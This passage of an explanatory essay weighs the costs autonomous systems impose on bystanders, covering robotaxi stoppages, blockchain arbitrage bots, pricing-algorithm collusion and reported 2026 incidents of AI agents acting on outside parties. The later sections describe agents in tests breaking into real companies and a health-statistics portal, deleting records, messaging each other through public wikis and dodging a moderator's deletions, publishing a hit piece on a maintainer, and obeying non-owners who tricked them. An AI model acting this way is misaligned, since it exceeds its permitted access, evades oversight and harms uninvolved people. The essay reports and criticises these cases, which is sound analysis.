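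A comparable event happened in China on the evening of March 31, 2026, when robotaxis from the technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, and police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) reports that, according to the authorities, the fault probably triggered a safety routine meant to bring a car into a state of minimal risk. Stopping may achieve that for a single car on a quiet street, but not on an elevated highway. Police reported no injuries, but Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of other vehicles running into the stopped cars.

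City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes a passenger who said she was too frightened to get out on the elevated road and that no help had come after an hour and a half. Passing traffic police eventually rescued her, so public workers also had to do the operator's job. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens in China, because the government does not publish crash data and, as Steven Shladover of UC Berkeley told Understanding AI, censors remove people's posts about robotaxis in trouble.

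### Empty miles

Robotaxis also take up road space when they work as intended. Waymo's cars carried a passenger for only about 54% of the miles they drove in California, according to a 2026 finding. An empty car on its way to a rider or a charger slows other traffic as much as a full one.

How much traffic this adds depends on what the passengers would have done otherwise, which the 54% figure doesn't measure. Ordinary taxis drive empty between fares too, so a rider who switches from a taxi may add little or nothing. A rider who would have taken the bus adds all 185 miles, because the bus runs anyway. Someone who leaves a car at home adds the 85 empty miles but frees a parking space.

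### Are the delays worth the crashes avoided?

Waymo estimates that, through the end of 2025, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. At the March hearing, it said its cars had 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths in San Francisco alone. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but Understanding AI found them consistent with the crash reports it read.

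If the 78 serious crashes were 82% fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 430, so Waymo avoided about 350 in seven months. This estimate is rough because the 82% covers a different period and a slightly different set of crashes. Many of the people spared were probably bystanders themselves, on foot or in other cars.

Suppose, generously, that each of the 1,593 stops on December 20 held up 20 people for five minutes. They would have lost about 2,700 hours, worth some $53,000 at $20 an hour. One serious injury can easily cost more than that. Waymo's current cars would have to cause ordinary delays far more often than anyone has reported to cancel out their safety gain over human drivers. This estimate excludes cases where an ambulance arrives 40 minutes late, because a single death could outweigh all the hours lost in traffic that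 night.

Cities don't have to accept all these delays to have fewer crashes, however. Some of the stopping probably does make the cars safer, as the Cruise case suggests, but a 53-minute hotline call prevented no crashes, and more staff would have shortened it. The fair way to judge delays like that is to compare a fleet that has enough staff for a bad night with one that doesn't.

The data are not yet good enough to show whether robotaxis block roads more often than human drivers do. Human drivers double-park, break down, run out of fuel and fail to make way for fire engines, but none of the sources on robotaxis give a per-mile rate for these problems. Waymo treats its regular stoppage reports as confidential and released the figures for December 20 as an exception. San Francisco's count of 42 incidents covers only driverless cars, and residents may be quicker to report a car with nobody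 in it than a badly parked van.

Even two reliable averages could mislead, because averages don't show how many vehicles stop at once. A city can plan around the constant nuisance of a thousand delivery vans that each block a lane on a different day. Robotaxis may block lanes less on most days, but a thousand of them may then stop together during a blackout or an earthquake, when ambulances most need the road.

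## What happens when trading and pricing agents experiment in live markets?

In a market, much of what one person loses goes to somebody else, whereas nobody gains the time a driver loses behind a stopped robotaxi. Economists call an effect *pecuniary* if it only changes a price and so moves money between people. A *real* cost uses something up, such as computing power or working time, or prevents a trade that would have left both sides better off.

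One price change can both transfer money from buyers to the seller and destroy value. Suppose a café sells coffee for $3, which is what it costs to make, and 100 people a day buy it. When the café raises the price to $4, 80 people still buy, and the extra $80 they pay goes to the café. The other 20 valued the coffee at between $3 and $4. If they valued it at $3.50 on average, they lose a total of $10 that nobody gains.

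The café's customers choose to trade with it, so they are not bystanders, even if they dislike the price. But if the café next door raises its price in response, that café's customers are bystanders to the first café's decision.

### Failed attempts on shared blockchains

A blockchain is a public record of transactions that many computers store and check. Each new block has room for a limited amount of computation, measured in *gas*, and users pay a fee for each unit. Layer-2 networks such as Base, Optimism and Arbitrum process transactions more cheaply than the Ethereum blockchain and periodically record the results on it.

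Arbitrage bots on these networks profit from price differences. If a token costs $1.00 on one exchange and $1.01 on another, a bot can buy it on the first and sell on the second. On Ethereum, bots can see pending transactions, so they can work out a profitable trade in advance and send a single transaction. Layer-2 networks usually hide pending transactions and charge tiny fees, so many bots there send a stream of transactions that check prices while they run and trade only if they find a profit. Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues named this practice "optimistic MEV" in *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (2025). MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from placing transactions at the right point in a block.

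Solmaz and colleagues looked for arbitrage bots by searching for profitable transactions that started and ended with the same token. From the programs behind these trades, they removed general-purpose trading services, labeled the rest as arbitrage bots, and counted every transaction sent to them. This method captures failed attempts, which leave no trade to find, but it misses any bot that never succeeded.

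In the first quarter of 2025, the bots used 51% of the gas on Base and 55% on Optimism, but paid only 23% and 17% of the fees. On Arbitrum, which had a minimum fee and faster blocks, they used 7% of the gas. Over the whole study, 6.3% of the bots' attempts on Base and 12% on Optimism led to a trade, compared with 95.8% on Ethereum. The median bot on Base paid only slightly less per unit of gas than the median for everyone else. Other users' average price was 3.5 times the bots' average, probably because some of those users pay a lot to go first.

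Low fees encourage more attempts. Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026), in *Blockspace Under Pressure*, model a block in which opportunities worth r arise and transactions run in random order. If the block contains S attempts, each earns r/(S + 1) on average, so bots keep joining until this equals the fee f for one attempt:

r / (S + 1) = f.

If r is $1 and f is one cent, the bots make 99 attempts and collect 99 cents. If f falls to a tenth of a cent, they make 999 attempts and collect 99.9 cents. In both cases they spend everything they collect on fees, which are a transfer to whoever runs the network. But the computation uses real resources, and it has grown tenfold for less than a cent of extra arbitrage. Something similar happened after March 2024, when an upgrade cut fees on layer-2 networks and Base increased its capacity. By June 2025, bots' use of gas on Base had grown 184-fold and other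 use about 11-fold.

When block space is scarce, trading bots' attempts raise fees and crowd out other users. The higher fees themselves only transfer money, but a user who gives up a worthwhile transaction suffers a real loss. When there is space to spare, the attempts mainly raise processing and storage costs for everyone who keeps a copy of the record. *There Will Be Spam* (Pahari, Messias and Torres, 2026) reports that a full history takes up 9.0 terabytes for Base, which started in 2023, and 3.5 terabytes for Ethereum, which started in 2015. Between September 2023 and July 2025, 37% of Base's transactions changed nothing in the record except the fees paid. Speculative bots sent 68% of these, or about a quarter of all transactions on Base.

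Developers who never trade can also be bystanders. Wang and colleagues report that Etherscan and other services for looking up blockchain data announced they would end free access for Base because its transaction volume had become too expensive to handle. The operator of Base is not a bystander in the same way, since it collects the fees and sets the capacity. Pahari and colleagues found that most speculative arbitrage bots on Base and Optimism lose money for their owners once failed attempts are counted.

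The problem has since shrunk on Base. Wu and Öz (2026), in *To Wait or To Probe*, counted 985.6 million failed arbitrage attempts there between June 2025 and February 2026, or 46 for every success. The failures used 20.9% of all gas and the successes 1.3%. Wang and colleagues, who identify bots differently, estimate that the bots' share of gas was mostly below 10% between March and June 2026, after Base had introduced a minimum fee and raised it several times.

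In an earlier change, made in July 2025, Base began ordering transactions in slices of a fifth of a second, which put slow, heavy searches at a disadvantage. Wu and Öz compared the four weeks before and after. The number of bots that searched widely on the network fell from 782 to 157, but their failed attempts rose slightly, from 68.4 million to 70.5 million, because the remaining bots tried more often.

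### Prices tried out on buyers

A seller that doesn't know what buyers will pay can learn by changing its price and watching sales. The best-known study of algorithms that do this is Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. It simulated two competing sellers, each run by *Q-learning*, a simple method for learning from rewards. In every period, each seller picks one of 15 prices after seeing the two prices from the period before. There are 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs of earlier prices, so each algorithm keeps a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 numbers. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the long-run profit from charging price a after seeing the pair of prices s. After each period, the algorithm updates one entry:

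new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × best Q in the next situation].

Here α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ, which is 0.95, is the weight on future profit. The algorithm is epsilon-greedy, and its chance of picking a random price in period t is

e^(−βt)

At β = 0.00001, the middle of the range that Calvano and colleagues tested, this formula gives a 37% chance of a random price after 100,000 periods. (They report 14%, which is the formula's value after 200,000 periods.) Each seller charges about 100,000 random prices in total, and the two settle down after 850,000 periods on average. If they changed prices every hour, settling down would take 97 years.

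Each unit costs $1 to make. Ordinary competition would lead to a price of about $1.47, and a monopolist would charge about $1.93. While both sellers still choose at random, the average price is $1.70. In the main example, the sellers' profits end up 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, which corresponds to a price of about $1.77 if both charge the same price.

Under the study's demand formula, every 100 potential buyers together lose about $18 per period while prices are random and about $26 after the algorithms have learned, compared with ordinary competition. Sellers gain about $19 of the $26. No one gains the remaining $7, because about ten people who would have bought at $1.47 no longer do.

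The $18 loss depends heavily on the range of prices the researchers permitted. It ran from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level, so random prices were bound to be high on average. Random prices centered on $1.47 would have left buyers slightly better off, since they could buy more when a price happened to be low. The $26 loss, by contrast, comes from what the algorithms learned. When one seller cuts its price, the other cuts too, and both then gradually return to high prices, so cutting is unprofitable. Nobody programmed the sellers to do this, and they do not communicate.

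The rival seller is also a bystander. Calvano and colleagues point out that one algorithm's random prices add noise that makes it harder for the other to learn. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2023) lets the sellers choose how much their algorithms explore and finds that they tend to explore more than is best for their joint profit. The extra exploration may benefit buyers.

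### How much of this happens in real markets?

No shop would test random prices for 97 years, so firms would presumably train a pricing algorithm in simulation first. Calvano and colleagues found that this training only partly carries over to new opponents. When they matched trained algorithms with new opponents, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time, so the algorithms would still do part of their learning on real customers.

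Newer algorithms can reach high prices faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a method that also updates its estimates for similar prices. This method could reach stable high prices in about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years of hourly changes. The rival's response made a price cut unprofitable in only 36% of the cases tested.

Frick also summarizes a study of German gas stations, where competitors' adoption of pricing algorithms raised the average margins of nearby stations by almost a third over a couple of years. A station that adopted an algorithm alone saw no significant change in margins. The study involved real buyers, but it does not show whether the software learned by trial and error or followed rules. In a survey cited by *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), 27% of companies that sell repricing software said their algorithms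 were self-learning.

Agents built on language models may need far fewer trials. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested them in a simulated market where products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer, which should push prices down to nearly cost. Agents that set a new price every period after reading the full price history, including the rival's prices, kept prices high. Other agents received only a summary of past results and chose a set of probabilities for different prices, which they revised every 25 periods. When two of these competed, prices moved toward the competitive level.

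How a seller sets up the model can matter as much as which model it uses. In some mixed pairs, one agent held a high price while the other regularly undercut it, and both stayed above cost. Buyers would face fewer random prices from such agents than from Q-learning agents, but where high prices emerge, they could arrive much sooner. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) cautions that existing studies typically use near-identical agents in highly simplified markets, so these results are a poor guide to how often real sellers would charge such high prices.

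### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, an automated system at the US stockbroker Knight Capital malfunctioned while processing 212 small customer orders and sent millions of orders into the market over 45 minutes. These resulted in over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares, according to the order that the SEC, the US markets regulator, issued against the firm.

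A firm that connects software to a live market without adequate safeguards involves other traders in discovering the software's faults, much as a robotaxi company involves other drivers. This applies to Knight even though it was not exploring in the narrow sense, since it wasn't trying to learn anything from the trades.

Knight itself lost $460 million, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Most of this was probably a transfer, because the prices that hurt Knight benefited whoever took the other side of its trades. Bystanders could gain or lose too. An investor who bought a stock while Knight's orders were pushing up its price paid too much, even if the seller was another ordinary investor with no connection to Knight. Such gains and losses cancel out in total, but not for each person. The SEC (2013) also said that the incident "disrupted the markets", which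 suggests some losses that were not transfers, such as the time other firms' staff spent working out what was happening.

A firm that doesn't foresee an accident may take too little care even when it will bear most of the loss. Knight had not taken the fairly obvious precaution of connecting its risk-monitoring tool to the system that sent orders, so trading did not stop automatically when losses passed a set limit. The $12 million it paid to settle the SEC's charges was less than 3% of what the accident had already cost it.

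### Do the experiments make markets work better?

Knight's orders made prices less informative because they came from a software fault, not from any view of what the 154 companies were worth. The orders did give some investors a ready buyer or seller, which partly supports the defense traders often make, that automated experiments correct wrong prices and add *liquidity*, meaning that people can trade quickly without moving the price much.

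The argument works better for arbitrage. When a bot closes a price gap between two exchanges, later users of both get a fairer price, and Wu and Öz count this as useful activity. But if several bots race to close the same gap, only the first is useful. Most of the failed attempts also seem avoidable, judging by Wu and Öz's figures. Bots that searched widely on the network made 23% of the successful arbitrages and 95% of the failed attempts, or about 192 failures per success. The other bots, which mostly chose a route before sending a transaction, had about three failures per success.

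Wide searching may be most useful in a new market, where nobody has yet worked out which routes are profitable. In September 2025, the launch of two tokens on Base attracted hundreds of these bots, most of which disappeared within weeks as other bots took over the trade. Over four weeks, bots that searched widely made 147 million failed attempts. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how much users gained from having the new tokens' prices corrected a little sooner, and transaction counts don't measure that.

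The argument may be stronger for pricing algorithms, because a seller that never tests a lower price cannot learn that it would be more profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites research attributing some seemingly collusive prices to imperfect exploration, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites a study in which Q-learning sellers that explored enough did not collude. Calvano and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with profits highest when the algorithms explored extensively. This may be because their exploration fades over time, so by the end neither seller tests lower prices.

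The type of exploration also affects prices. Bichler and colleagues ran markets of conventional learning algorithms for 10 million periods, and most ended near the competitive price. One standard algorithm is based on optimism under uncertainty, which works well for a single learner playing a slot machine. When both sellers used it, prices stayed close to the maximum allowed.

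## What happens when agents try things on strangers' systems and on strangers' time?

Trading bots mostly act in markets open to anyone, but in 2026 several AI companies disclosed that agents in training or testing had broken into strangers' computer systems. Other agents have sent emails, bug reports and code that people then had to read. In nearly every case, the agent's task had nothing to do with the people affected.

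### Tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had given them a benchmark of hacking ability, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cyber agency. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity, told Scientific American that the agent did what it was asked and simply cheated, so it had not gone rogue. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI noticed the intrusion only well after it had ended and the FBI had learned of it. Hugging Face therefore had to respond without OpenAI's help.

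Anthropic then checked its own tests, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases among 141,006 test runs. In each case, the model's exercise was to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

In the first case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Anthropic later reported that the model also deleted records. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the Python package registry. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans packages for malware, and the model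 then entered more of that company's systems. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The earliest of these three incidents happened in April. Anthropic started looking on July 23, found all three by the next day, and notified the affected organizations on July 27. The two organizations it could reach had noticed nothing. In August it found a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. The owners of those systems did not learn of this for at least six months.

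In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which seemed to have mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. By September, it had changed its mind. Its alignment assessment found "biased reasoning", in which the models disregarded or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, and recklessness, meaning they were willing to pursue the task even when that could do harm.

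Experiments on Mythos 5 support this judgment. Researchers reran the model from various points in the incident, editing the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed single pieces of that evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the preceding history, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

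Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so a clear statement of what was off limits might have prevented the attack. The research model may have stopped by chance, because it carried on in most reruns.

Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack anything and Anthropic's products have safeguards that these tests lacked. But when Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the result is a poor guide to what they would do to a real company.

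Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### A search for health statistics

The Australian case is more worrying in one respect, because OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, a task that did not involve hacking. On June 19, 2026, the agent tried to get non-public data from one Australian institute and failed. It then tried a variation on a new bystander. It broke into a different agency's portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

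OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. Australia's deputy prime minister called the data "not particularly sensitive", and it has since become public. Most of the disruption came from the response. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), the government closed the portal, which was popular with researchers and academics, and moved the data to more secure systems. Security staff worked overnight to confirm the flaw, and a taskforce and a government review followed.

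OpenAI had documented the breach internally by August 12. It sent its first notice on September 10, 83 days after the breach, to an email address meant for tips from the public. Agency staff saw the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized and said it should have handled its response better. Australia now plans an AI safety regulator.

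### A wiki turned into a message board

Agents can intrude on a website without breaking into it. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes agents that OpenAI had apparently given a web research benchmark. They found that they could edit public wikis and spent weeks leaving each other messages there about the benchmark. Outside researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, according to Reuters. When a moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup whose name started with ZZZ, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

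DseWiki's operator spent hours cleaning up. The researchers found the edits in late August, and OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks, according to Nolan (2026). A spokesperson said OpenAI had acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents. But Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts six of the affected wikis, told Reuters the company had not been in touch.

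OpenAI now calls such posts "agent spam" and counts them among the incidents it notifies outsiders about, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). By September 26 it had notified more than 100 organizations. A notice doesn't always mean a breach, since OpenAI also sends one when it cannot tell whether information was meant to be public. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's review to find these cases covers about 50 petabytes of records and costs more than $500,000 a day. Three weeks later, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents and rated two of them critical, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

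Hardly any bystanders would have the resources for such a search, and most would not know there was anything to look for. The number of known cases therefore depends heavily on how hard developers look, and a company that reports many incidents may simply have searched more thoroughly than one that reports none.

### Volunteers who read what agents send

An agent can also take a stranger's time just by sending something. The volunteers who maintain open-source software have to read every report they receive, because one among many bad ones may describe a serious flaw.

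In 2019, the project behind curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, started paying rewards for reports of security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of the reports in 2025 were AI "slop", meaning plausible machine-written text that described no real flaw. Only about 5% of all reports described a genuine vulnerability. Three or four people read each report, and each could spend half an hour to three hours on it.

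If a report takes h hours of volunteers' time and a share p of reports is genuine, the volunteers spend

h / p

hours for each real flaw. With three people who spend an hour each, that is 60 hours at p = 5%. Stenberg has said that over 15% of reports were genuine in earlier years, which would make it less than 20 hours. However, the figures also imply that about three-quarters of all reports were wrong without being obvious slop, so AI may explain only part of the decline.

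Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. This removed the incentive to send in guesses, but it also took the reward away from people who find real flaws, just as a website's anti-bot defenses shut out some legitimate readers.

AI tools have helped curl too. The security researcher Joshua Rogers used them to compile a list of possible defects, which led to about 50 fixes in autumn 2025. By spring 2026, Stenberg was reporting that the slop had largely disappeared and that a growing number of good reports, most made with AI, had replaced it. These reports still take up volunteers' time, but everyone who uses curl benefits from the fixes.

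Maintainers sometimes reject a contribution for reasons other than its quality. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, turned it down because the project had set that task aside for newcomers. The practice a beginner would get from writing the code was worth much more than the speed improvement, and accepting the agent's version would have taken away that chance to learn.

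In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh writes that the agent then looked into his past contributions and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. It later posted an apology. At first nobody knew whose agent it was, so Shambaugh had no one to complain to. An anonymous operator eventually came forward and said they had given the agent little supervision. The agent therefore burdened Shambaugh with much more than the few minutes of work it takes to reject a change.

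### Unwanted emails and requests for help

AI Village, a project of the nonprofit Sage, gives several AI agents computers, a group chat and a shared goal. Willison reconstructed what happened on Christmas Day 2025 and found that the goal was "Do random acts of kindness". According to AI Village's own summary, quoted by the Linux news site It's FOSS, the agents took this to mean they should "send hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers". One agent emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, to thank him, and he was furious. After two other well-known programmers complained, the agents switched to building a prototype that people could opt into.

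Deleting a thank-you note takes seconds, so the recipients lost little time. But Willison argues that thanks from an AI system cannot feel meaningful, in which case no benefit offsets even that small loss. The time it takes to write notes also limits how many a person sends. Someone who writes 300 notes at five minutes each spends 25 hours on them and will probably consider whether the recipients want them, while an agent's principal spends almost no time.

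At Carnegie Mellon University, robots called CoBots run errands in an office building but have no arms, so they ask people to press the elevator buttons. If nobody is at the elevator, a robot can go and find someone. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso (2012) surveyed potential helpers about how far they would walk, how often they would help and when they minded being interrupted, then designed a planning method that weighs these preferences against the robot's waiting time. Few other agents take strangers' time into account in this way. In Atlanta in 2026, Waymo instead tried paying delivery drivers to close car doors that passengers had left open.

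### Whose instructions does an agent follow?

In most of these cases, the agent approached the stranger. Shapira and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse in *Agents of Chaos*. They ran six agents for two weeks on a live server of the chat service Discord and gave each one email, its own files and unrestricted control of a virtual machine. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, some making ordinary requests and others trying to trick them.

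*Agents of Chaos* reports ten vulnerabilities and six cases of safe behavior. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners. One gave a non-owner a file with 124 email records. In another case, an agent refused to reveal a Social Security number contained in an email, but forwarded the whole email, number included, when asked differently. In a third case, someone posing as an agent's owner got the agent to send its contacts a false accusation against an invented person. The paper also lists uncontrolled use of computing resources and denial of service among the failures.

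These failures can harm people who have never dealt with the agent. An agent could have given a stranger emails from anyone who had written to its owner. If the accused person had been real, the false message could have damaged their reputation. The study does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because many of the researchers were trying to cause failures. The agents also had instructions to help any researcher who asked, which partly explains why they obeyed non-owners.

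An agent that ignored everyone except its owner would create a different problem, since a bystander could not tell it to stop. If an agent wrongly obeys a stranger who asks it to stop editing a wiki, its owner loses some time, whereas wrongly giving a stranger access to the owner's mailbox may cost other people their privacy. A sensible agent could therefore stop when almost anyone asks it to, but refuse a stranger's request for the mailbox.

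### Experiments on people who have not agreed

University researchers normally need people's consent to experiment on them, while companies that test different versions of a website usually don't ask for it. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas, Crawford and colleagues (2016) examined AI systems that run experiments autonomously. They asked how to design such systems, how the systems affect users, and why some common safeguards may not work on them. They considered these questions urgent because large populations depend on services, such as transportation and healthcare, where such systems could operate.

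In an ordinary website test, a person writes the versions, and a reviewer can read them before any user sees them. An autonomous system may choose what to try, and on whom, while it is running, so a consent form could describe the kinds of things it might do but not list them all. Bird and colleagues were mainly concerned with users, who at least know that they are using a service. DseWiki's operator had no relationship with OpenAI and was never given a consent form.

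Medical ethics has a similar gap. US rules on research protect "human subjects", roughly the people whom researchers interact with or collect private information about, and a bystander is usually neither. In *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research*, Shah, Kimmelman, Lyerly and colleagues (2018) argue that existing rules deal poorly with risks to bystanders. One example is a proposed trial that would have deliberately infected volunteers with the Zika virus. A volunteer could have infected a pregnant sexual partner, and the virus could have severely harmed her baby. In 2017 an expert panel concluded that the trial was not yet justified, largely because of this risk, but left open a later trial with better protection for bystanders. Consent could not have solved the problem, because nobody could identify everyone a volunteer might infect.

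The usual reply to a demand for consent is that it would stop ordinary innovation as well. If each of 1,000 bystanders would agree with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, the chance that all of them agree is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about one in 23,000. Nobody could open a noisy café or change a bus timetable on those terms. Consent rules that apply only to experiments can also backfire. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, found that people often disapproved of a randomized comparison between two policies even when they would accept either one for everybody. A company that faces such objections may simply impose a change on everyone and never learn whether it did harm.

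This reply is a convincing argument against giving every road user a veto over robotaxis, but it does little to excuse the break-ins. Each system had an owner who could have been asked, and its access controls already amounted to a refusal. People research medical spending every day without breaking into a portal, so the agent's principal would have lost very little if the agent had respected that refusal.

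Other philosophers have proposed conditions under which people may impose risks without everyone's consent. Sven Ove Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, which others may override if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger each other but all get to use the roads. A volunteer who reads an agent's false bug reports may get nothing comparable in return.

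*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (Van de Poel, 2016) treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society and lists 16 conditions the experiment should meet. Among other things, there should be no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge, and the experimenters should contain the risks, watch for harm and be able to stop. The people exposed should be informed, and a democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment.

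Anthropic's tests fell short of several of these conditions. Tests on a properly closed network would have measured the same hacking skills, and for months nobody was watching closely enough to notice the open connection. Robotaxi companies have a better case that some lessons can only be learned on real streets, although a drill could have taught them some of what they learned from the San Francisco blackout. Informing people is the easiest condition to meet once a developer knows whom its agent has affected. Emailing the host of a wiki takes a few minutes, far less than the wiki's operator spent cleaning up.

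## How can the costs be measured?

The operator of DseWiki lost hours of work, an ambulance in San Francisco arrived 40 minutes late, and Read the Docs ran up a bandwidth bill of over $5,000. Comparing such different losses requires a common definition. The harm to bystanders is what they lose compared with what would have happened without the agent's action:

H = Σ [vᵢ(without) − vᵢ(with)]

Here vᵢ(with) is how well off bystander i is after the action, in money, and vᵢ(without) is how well off they would have been without it. Σ is the sum over all bystanders. H is the external cost E from the inequality V + S ≥ c + E, measured after the event. S already includes what other people gain from the agent's discoveries, so those gains should not also reduce H.

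Nobody can observe vᵢ(without), because the agent did act. Estimating H requires choosing a comparison, dividing the harm among the agents if several caused it together, and getting data that companies often keep private.

### Compared with what?

The measured cost depends on what the agent's search is compared with. An agent that checks the price of a kettle on 200 sites, at two cents per site, imposes a total cost of $4.00 compared with no search at all. The added cost when people switch to agents is about $3.90, compared with a person who would have looked at five sites. The avoidable part is $3.74, compared with an agent that stops after 13 sites.

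These figures are close, but the choice of comparison can also determine whether a visit counts as a cost or a saving. An assistant that downloads only the text of a page costs the site more than no visit would, but it may cost the site less than the reader it replaces.

A good comparison can be hard to find, as it was for the San Francisco blackout. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, found 36 more incidents with driverless cars that day than on the previous Saturday. That difference does not measure the harm the cars did, because the traffic lights were working on the earlier Saturday. The right comparison is a blackout without the stopped cars, which never happened.

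Researchers sometimes estimate these costs by comparing places. Suppose that during a blackout, buses ran 12 minutes late on streets with many robotaxis and eight minutes late on streets with few. If the streets were otherwise alike, the four-minute difference would be an estimate of the delay the robotaxis caused. They probably wouldn't be alike, because robotaxis go where the riders are, and busy streets jam first.

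SFMTA argues that preparing for the next emergency matters more than precise attribution. That is reasonable for an emergency plan, which has to work no matter who is to blame, but it doesn't help a regulator who wants to set a fine or compare robotaxis with human drivers.

A website can estimate what AI crawlers cost it by blocking them and comparing its traffic before and after. When Read the Docs did this, its traffic for downloaded files fell by about 600 gigabytes a day. At seven cents a gigabyte, the crawlers had been costing it about $42 a day in bandwidth. Something else might have changed at the same time, so a better test would block a crawler on randomly chosen days and compare those days with the rest.

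### What a blocked lane costs

A simple model can supply the comparison for a road. Suppose 600 vehicles an hour use a lane that can carry 1,800, and a robotaxi blocks it for ten minutes so that nobody can get around. Ten vehicles arrive every minute, so the queue reaches 100. When the robotaxi leaves, 30 vehicles a minute can drive off while ten more arrive, so the queue shrinks by 20 a minute and clears in five minutes.

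The queue therefore lasts 15 minutes and averages 50 vehicles, which makes 750 vehicle-minutes, or 12.5 vehicle-hours. In general, if a vehicles arrive per hour, the lane can carry m per hour, and the blockage lasts T hours, the total delay is

D = a × m × T² / (2 × (m − a)).

Because T is squared, a blockage that lasts twice as long causes four times as much delay. More people join the queue and each waits longer, so a 20-minute stop causes 50 vehicle-hours of delay. Traffic volume matters just as much. At 1,200 vehicles an hour, the ten-minute stop also causes 50 vehicle-hours of delay, and at 60 an hour, late at night, it causes less than one.

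The squared term also makes averages misleading. Suppose one fleet has ten stops of ten minutes each on the 600-vehicle road, and another has nine stops of five minutes and one of 55. Both average ten minutes, but the first fleet causes 125 vehicle-hours of delay and the second causes about 406. The median is misleading too, because the second fleet's median stop is five minutes, which makes it look better than the first.

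The formula can overestimate delays, because drivers change lanes or turn off. It can also underestimate them, because a queue of 100 vehicles may reach back through several intersections and block the cross streets. Measuring delay in vehicle-hours also gives a bus carrying 40 people the same weight as a car carrying one.

### When several agents cause one harm

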